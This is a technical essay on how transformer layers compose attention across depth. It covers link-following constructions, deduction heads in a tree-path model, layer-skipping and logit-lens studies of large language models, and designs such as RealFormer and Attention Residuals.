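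### Following a chain of links

An induction head follows one link, from the current token to the token after its most recent earlier occurrence. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied models that must follow $k$ links in a row. In the text "baebcabebdea", the last letter is *a*. The previous *a* is the sixth letter and *b* comes after it, so the answer for one link is *b*. The *b* before that one is the fourth letter and *c* comes after it, so the answer for two links is *c*. If $t_i$ is the token at position $i$, one link leads to

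$$f(i) = \max\{\,j \le i : t_{j-1} = t_i\,\}$$

and the task is to output the token reached by applying $f$ to the current position $k$ times.

This seems to need a layer for every link. Sanford and colleagues proved that $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers are enough, which is 5 for $k = 8$. The method is to double the number of links in each layer. Suppose the links from position 60 lead to positions 52, 47, 41, 33, 28, 19, 11 and 4:

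1. Layer 1 copies each token to the next position, as a previous-token head does.
2. Layer 2 follows one link from every position. Position 60 now holds the number 52, position 52 holds 47, and so on.
3. In layer 3, position 60 attends to position 52 and copies the 47 it finds there. Every other position does the same, so each now holds its second link, and position 47 holds 33.
4. In layer 4, position 60 attends to position 47 and copies 33, its fourth link. Position 33 meanwhile acquires its own fourth link, which is 4.
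5. In layer 5, position 60 attends to position 33 and copies 4, its eighth link, together with the token there.

Doubling works because a transformer follows the links from all positions at the same time. A recurrent network, which reads the text in order, needs at least $k$ layers or a width proportional to $n/k^6$ for a text of $n$ tokens.

This computation involves both multiplication and redirection. Layer 4 attends to position 47 because layer 3 put that number into layer 4's query, and it copies content that layer 3 had already moved there. The product of the attention maps of layers 2 to 5 puts all of position 60's weight on position 4, the correct source, but it doesn't show why each layer attended to the position it did.

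The construction needs only one head per layer and a width that doesn't grow with the length of the text. But it assumes that the model can compute any function of the vector at a single position, which a real MLP can only approximate. The stated formula also seems to give slightly too few layers when $k$ isn't a power of two. It gives three layers for $k = 3$, but the third layer in the proof gets only from one link to two.

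Sanford and colleagues also argue that the number of layers must grow at least as fast as $\log k$. This result depends on a conjecture, unlike the one-layer bound they proved for ordinary induction. The conjecture is that a group of computers exchanging short messages needs a minimum number of rounds to distinguish one large ring of points from two rings half the size. Such a group can simulate a transformer layer in a fixed number of rounds, so if a much shallower transformer could follow the links, the computers could distinguish the rings in fewer rounds than the conjecture allows. The argument covers models whose width times number of heads is well below $k$.

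Sanford and colleagues then trained models with 2 to 6 layers on texts of 100 tokens with a four-letter alphabet. The two-layer model reliably followed one link, and each additional layer roughly doubled the number of links the model could follow, up to 16 with six layers. Doubling the width and the number of heads helped about as much as adding a layer but took many more parameters. The wider five-layer model has 4.0 million, compared with 1.2 million for the narrower six-layer model.

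The six-layer model seems to have learned something close to doubling. On one example with 16 links, heads in layers 3 to 6 attended mostly to positions 1, 2, 3 and 8 links back, compared with 1, 2, 4 and 8 in the construction. This evidence comes from looking at attention maps, without interventions.

### A model that climbs a tree

Interventions on a small model provide stronger evidence in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024). The model has six layers with one attention head each. Its prompt lists the parent–child pairs of a 16-node tree, then gives a goal and the root, and the model must write the path from the root to the goal. At each fork, it has to work out which branch leads to the goal before writing the next node. It wrote the entire path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 trees that were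 not in its training data.

The model works backwards from the goal. The first layer's head copies each parent to its child's position and copies the goal to the last position. The second layer's head finds the pair in which the goal is the child and copies the parent to the last position. Each later head does the same for the node that the previous head found. Suppose 3 is the parent of 7, 7 is the parent of 12, and the goal is 12. Layer 2 copies 7 to the last position and layer 3 copies 3, so if the path has reached 3, the next node is 7.

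Brinkmann and colleagues call these deduction heads. A deduction head matches on the token already at a position and copies the token that an earlier head moved there, whereas an induction head reverses these roles. The deduction head uses V-composition with the first layer's head and Q-composition with the head in the layer just before it.

To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced a head's output with its output on a different tree. If layer 4's head supplies only the node three levels above the goal, the replacement should not lower the model's performance when both trees have the same node in that position. For paths of up to five steps, these replacements preserved nearly all of the model's performance.

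Five steps is the limit because the first layer only prepares the pairs. On longer paths, the model also climbs from other nodes at positions it doesn't otherwise need, such as commas, and then joins the partial paths at the last position. Replacing the contents of these positions after layer 4 had little or no effect on paths of up to five steps, but a clear effect on longer ones. On long paths, the last two heads also switch to raising the scores of the current node's children that have children of their own, which amounts to an informed guess.

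The tree model shows that training can produce a chain of heads, each using the result of the one before. But the model was trained on only one task, which required several steps. Brinkmann and colleagues also analysed only prompts that listed the tree from the leaves upwards.

### Skipping layers in a large model

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) found much less evidence of such chains in large language models. Most of its results come from Llama 3.1 70B on ten grade-school maths problems.

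They skipped one layer at a time and measured how this changed the output of every later layer. If a layer normally adds $\delta$ to the residual stream and adds $\delta'$ after the skip, the relative change is

$$\frac{\lVert \delta - \delta' \rVert}{\lVert \delta \rVert}$$

For example, if a layer normally adds (3, 4) but adds (3, 3.5) after the skip, the relative change is 0.1. Csordás and colleagues took the largest change over all positions and prompts so that even a rarely used connection would count.

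Layers in the first half strongly influenced later layers. Layers in the second half worked mostly independently, with little influence on one another, but skipping them affected the prediction at the current position about as much as skipping layers in the first half.

In another version of the experiment, more relevant to attention, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only up to a certain position in the text and measured the changes only at later positions. Information can pass between positions only through attention, so this tests whether later positions use what the layer wrote at earlier ones. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had almost no effect on later positions, except for a few layers at the top. Attention heads in late layers may still collect information from earlier positions, but most of that information must come from the first half of the model.

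Csordás and colleagues also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to an intermediate vector to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. From around the middle of the model, this prediction quickly approached the final one. At about the same depth, the layers' outputs became smaller relative to the residual stream, and attention outputs fell most sharply. The researchers conclude that the second half of the model mainly refines the probabilities for the next token.

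These measurements can miss a connection between two heads. A layer's output is the sum of the outputs of its MLP and all its heads, so a large change in one head can be a small change for the layer. In GPT-2 small, for instance, the inhibition heads and the name mover heads whose attention they redirect are all in the second half of the model.

Csordás and colleagues did find some direct connections when they removed one layer's output from another layer's input without letting the change spread. A few pairs of layers, not always close together, showed strong effects. This fits Wang's map of GPT-2 small, in which exceptional connections were more common between distant layers than between neighbouring ones.

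Csordás and colleagues also compared a 28-layer and a 48-layer version of Qwen 2.5 by training linear maps to predict the larger model's residual stream from the smaller one's. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, such as layer 14 in the smaller model and layer 24 in the larger. They infer that the larger model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers. However, even the best matches can be imperfect, so the larger model may also compute things that the smaller one doesn't.

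The pattern also appears in protein models. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) examined 26 versions of these models and found that useful computation was often concentrated in some layers, while the others mainly made small refinements.

### Early guesses and late choices

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, used a tuned lens to examine the intermediate predictions of four models with up to 8 billion parameters. A tuned lens passes each layer's vectors through a trained linear map before applying the final matrix. In Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time after the first layer, compared with about a third after the last. Around 80% of these early predictions changed by the end, so later layers often replaced the prediction instead of adjusting it.

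A lens trained to predict well from little information might guess common tokens whatever the model is doing. To check for this, Gupta and colleagues trained lenses with far fewer updates for common tokens. The most common token still dominated the early predictions when its updates were cut a thousandfold.

Different kinds of token reached the top at different depths. These are the average layers at which the model's eventual choice first ranked highest in Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers:

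| Predicted token | Layer |
|---|---|
| Determiner, such as "the" | About 5 |
| Noun, verb or adjective | About 20 |
| One-token fact | About 15 |
| First token of a three-token fact | About 27 |
| Second token of the same fact | About 20 |
| Third token of the same fact | About 12 |

After "The Statue of Liberty is located in", for instance, "New" would take more layers to predict than "York" or "City". Gupta and colleagues conclude that easier predictions use less depth. But a lens shows when an answer becomes readable, and the model runs every layer regardless. A word may be readable at layer 5 because it is common, before the model has used the context that makes it correct.

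On multiple-choice questions, the models usually moved the permitted answers to the top of their predictions in the first half of their layers and selected one in the second half. Gupta and colleagues tested this by taking the vector at the answer position in a question about sentiment and patching it into a question with options A to D. The model still output a letter when they patched an early layer, but it output "positive" or "negative" when they patched a later one.

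A later layer can build on earlier attention and adjust the output at the same time. In a multiple-choice question, choosing B over C changes only the output probabilities, but the choice may depend on heads that attend to whichever option earlier layers marked as correct, as it did in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The name mover heads in GPT-2 small also adjust the output and rely on earlier heads. Evidence that late layers mostly affect the current prediction therefore doesn't show that their attention is independent of earlier attention.

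### Do harder problems use more layers?

If models solve problems by combining intermediate results, we might expect problems with more steps to use more layers. Csordás and colleagues computed a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's influence on later positions. The score didn't rise with the difficulty of competition maths problems, or with the number of facts needed to answer a question. They used 20 examples at each level.

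Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended this to Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes. One of their measures is the cosine similarity between a layer's output and the stream. A negative value suggests that the layer erases something from the stream, and a positive value suggests that it strengthens what is there. The table shows how far through each model the average turned from negative to positive, as a fraction of its depth:

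| Model | Layers | Everyday situations | Grade-school maths | Competition maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 7B | 28 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 14B | 48 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| 32B | 64 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

Hu and colleagues regard these fractions as roughly constant. All four models have a higher fraction for grade-school maths than for everyday situations, but the hardest problems don't have the highest fraction, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the differences. Versions of the models trained to write out long chains of reasoning used no more of their depth. Hu and colleagues suggest that those models reason better because they write more intermediate steps, not because they compute more deeply for each token.

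The paper's measures are somewhat unstable, by its own account. One version of the logit lens put the 1.5B reasoning model's effective depth at layer 1 on grade-school maths, but at layers 20 and 24 on the other two tests.

*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found partly different results with a more controlled task. The model reads a story that gives a chain of family relations, then must complete a sentence with the relation between two people. For example, if John is Michael's son and Elizabeth is John's sister, then Elizabeth is Michael's daughter. Every answer is a single token, and difficulty depends only on the number of relations, which ranges from 2 to 10.

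In several of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the correct answer began to appear several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference. Curth and colleagues also changed one relation word in a story, then restored its original vector at different layers. If restoring the vector at a given layer no longer brings back the original answer, the information must have already moved to other positions. In longer stories it generally moved in earlier layers, leaving the models more layers to combine it.

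Curth and colleagues suggest that Hu and colleagues missed these differences because they defined difficulty loosely and averaged over many tokens. But the new evidence is limited too. Curth and colleagues used up to 30 stories for each patching result. They also found that the final position starts to collect information sooner in longer stories, but this pattern didn't appear with more varied relations.

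The late layers in their experiment also didn't always improve the answer. Phi-4-Reasoning ranked the right answer first for up to half of the ten-relation stories at intermediate layers, but for only 10% after the last layer, where it often predicted a blank to fill in. This may be because the model was trained on a different prompt format.

We would expect doubling to produce only a small difference in depth. Following 10 links instead of 2 takes three more layers, and following 4 instead of 2 takes one, which would be hard to detect in an average over dozens of layers. Doubling doesn't fully explain the result for questions about several facts, though. To name the capital of the country where an author was born, a model that reasons step by step must recall the country before it can look up the capital. Doubling can't combine facts that the model hasn't yet retrieved from its weights,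 so later steps should happen in later layers. Csordás and colleagues found no sign of this.

Training affects how models use depth. After Curth and colleagues trained all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the family stories, longer chains took more layers, and words in the middle of a story held information about earlier relations. These models lost their general language ability and did worse on chains longer than those in training. When Curth and colleagues instead made small changes to only the attention weights, the models kept their language ability and handled the longer chains, but their answers became readable at about the same depth for short and long chains.

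Csordás and colleagues likewise found that small models trained from scratch on maths used more layers for later steps, especially if they weren't trained to predict the questions. Most of their tests on a fine-tuned Llama model showed no such change. The limited use of depth in large language models therefore seems to come at least partly from what they train on.

### Does each map sharpen the one before?

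In the model that followed 16 links, the heads that Sanford and colleagues inspected took nearly all their content from a single position, in the first layer as well as the last. Later heads differed in which position they attended to. This doesn't fit the sharpening reading, which predicts that attention narrows from layer to layer.

Similar maps in neighbouring layers don't establish sharpening, because the layers can still move different content. In the worked example with eight links, layers 2 and 3 have identical maps, and position 60 attends to position 52 in both. Position 60 copies the number 52 in layer 2 and then the number 47 in layer 3, which position 52 has acquired in the meantime.

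Sharing a map across layers would save a model from computing new queries and keys, but the same example shows that the model could then need more layers to follow a chain of links. If every layer after the second reused the second layer's map, position 60 would attend to position 52 each time and advance by only one link per layer. Following eight links would take nine layers instead of five, and six layers would follow 5 links instead of 16.

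A milder restriction would let each layer compute its own weights, but only over positions selected in layer 2. Position 60 needs to attend to positions 47 and 33 in later layers, so the selection would have to include them before anything at position 60 indicates that they matter. Sharing should therefore do little harm to heads with stable targets, such as previous-token heads or heads that attend to a sink, and the most harm to heads whose targets depend on the output of earlier heads. The total effect on a language model would depend on how much it relies on each kind.

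Attention sinks could produce the narrowing that Cai and colleagues reported. Suppose a head gives a sink 0.9 of its weight and splits the rest equally among seven other tokens. The entropy is 0.75 bits, compared with 3 bits for even attention over all eight, even though the head doesn't distinguish between the seven. Comparisons across depths should therefore exclude the sink from the entropy calculation.

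Attention distance is also an ambiguous measure. Csordás and colleagues discuss earlier work in which attention to the five preceding tokens gradually declined with depth. They point out that this could mean later heads attend to more distant tokens or spread their attention over more tokens. Sharper attention in later heads would fit the first explanation better.

### Passing attention scores to the next layer

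Some transformers do pass attention from layer to layer. In RealFormer, the design by He and colleagues, each head adds its new scores to the total from the corresponding head in the layer below, and applies the softmax to the sum. Since $e^{a+b} = e^a e^b$, each weight equals the previous layer's weight multiplied by a new factor, then rescaled so that the row sums to 1:

$$A^{l}_{ij} = \frac{A^{l-1}_{ij}\, e^{s^{l}_{ij}}}{\sum_m A^{l-1}_{im}\, e^{s^{l}_{im}}}$$

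This matches popular descriptions of ordinary transformers, in which each layer weights the weightings of the layer before. Adding scores across layers also tends to sharpen attention. If three successive layers each give one token a score of 1 and another a score of 0, the first token's weight rises from 0.73 to 0.88 to 0.95. To make the two weights equal again, the fourth layer would have to score the first token 3 lower than the second.

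He and colleagues trained versions of BERT with and without this change and measured how often they correctly filled in a hidden word:

| Model | Parameters | Standard BERT | BERT normalised before each part | RealFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 110 million | 70.20% | 69.74% | 70.42% |
| Large | 340 million | 73.64% | 73.21% | 73.94% |
| Extra large | 1 billion | 73.72% | 73.53% | 74.76% |

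The large RealFormer averaged 84.53 on a set of language-understanding tasks, compared with 84.01 for standard BERT. The gains are modest except in the largest model, where training the standard version was unstable and sometimes failed. He et al. suggest that RealFormer stabilises training, which could explain much of the improvement at that size. Their largest model also averaged the attention scores from successive layers instead of adding them, because a sum keeps growing with depth.

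These results show that layers can use earlier scores if they receive them, but not that ordinary layers reconstruct those scores from the residual stream. He and colleagues observed that RealFormer's attention was sparser and more correlated across layers than that of the standard models. This suggests that a standard transformer's attention maps differ more from one another than they would if each layer revised the previous map. The small gains for models of ordinary size also suggest that a model loses little by computing each map from scratch.

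Evolving Attention, the 2021 design by Wang, Yang and colleagues, applies a convolution to the attention maps it passes between layers, so a weight in one layer can also affect neighbouring entries in the next layer's map. Its gains would have the same limitation if used as evidence about ordinary transformers.

### Attending over earlier layers

Attention Residuals weight the outputs of earlier layers, not their attention maps. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) describes this as attention over depth instead of over tokens. Each layer has one learned query, but the keys come from those earlier outputs, so the weights can differ from token to token.

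*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) explains that the motive is a problem the Kimi Team calls dilution. An ordinary residual stream adds every output with the same weight and grows longer with depth, so each layer's share of it shrinks. If 100 earlier outputs are perpendicular and equally long, their sum is ten times as long as any one of them, and another output of that length can change the stream only slightly. Csordás and colleagues mention the same growth as a reason later layers contribute less. A model could compensate with larger weights in its later layers, but common training methods penalise large weights.

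With Attention Residuals, a layer's weights on earlier outputs add up to 1, and the layer can increase the share of a useful output. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes the full version as treating attention and MLP outputs as separate sources, so a later layer can give more weight to the information a particular attention layer moved. The design normalises the outputs before comparing them with the query, because otherwise an output could receive a large weight just for having a large magnitude. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* keeps a learned scaling factor in this step because it improved the model's performance, though it can bring back some of the differences in magnitude. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* adds several independent sets of weights over the earlier outputs without adding parameters.

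This could strengthen every kind of composition, since a layer's queries, keys and values all come from the weighted sum. But a large weight on an earlier attention layer's output doesn't show which of its heads mattered, or whether the output changed where the later layer attended. Better performance from Attention Residuals would support the idea that plain addition limits what later layers can use, but it could also mean the model is easier to train. To separate these explanations, researchers could train two models that differ only in their residual connections, then repeat Csordás and colleagues' experiment of skipping a layer at earlier positions on both. If dilution keeps ordinary late layers from building on one another, skipping a late layer should have a larger effect on later positions in the model with Attention Residuals.
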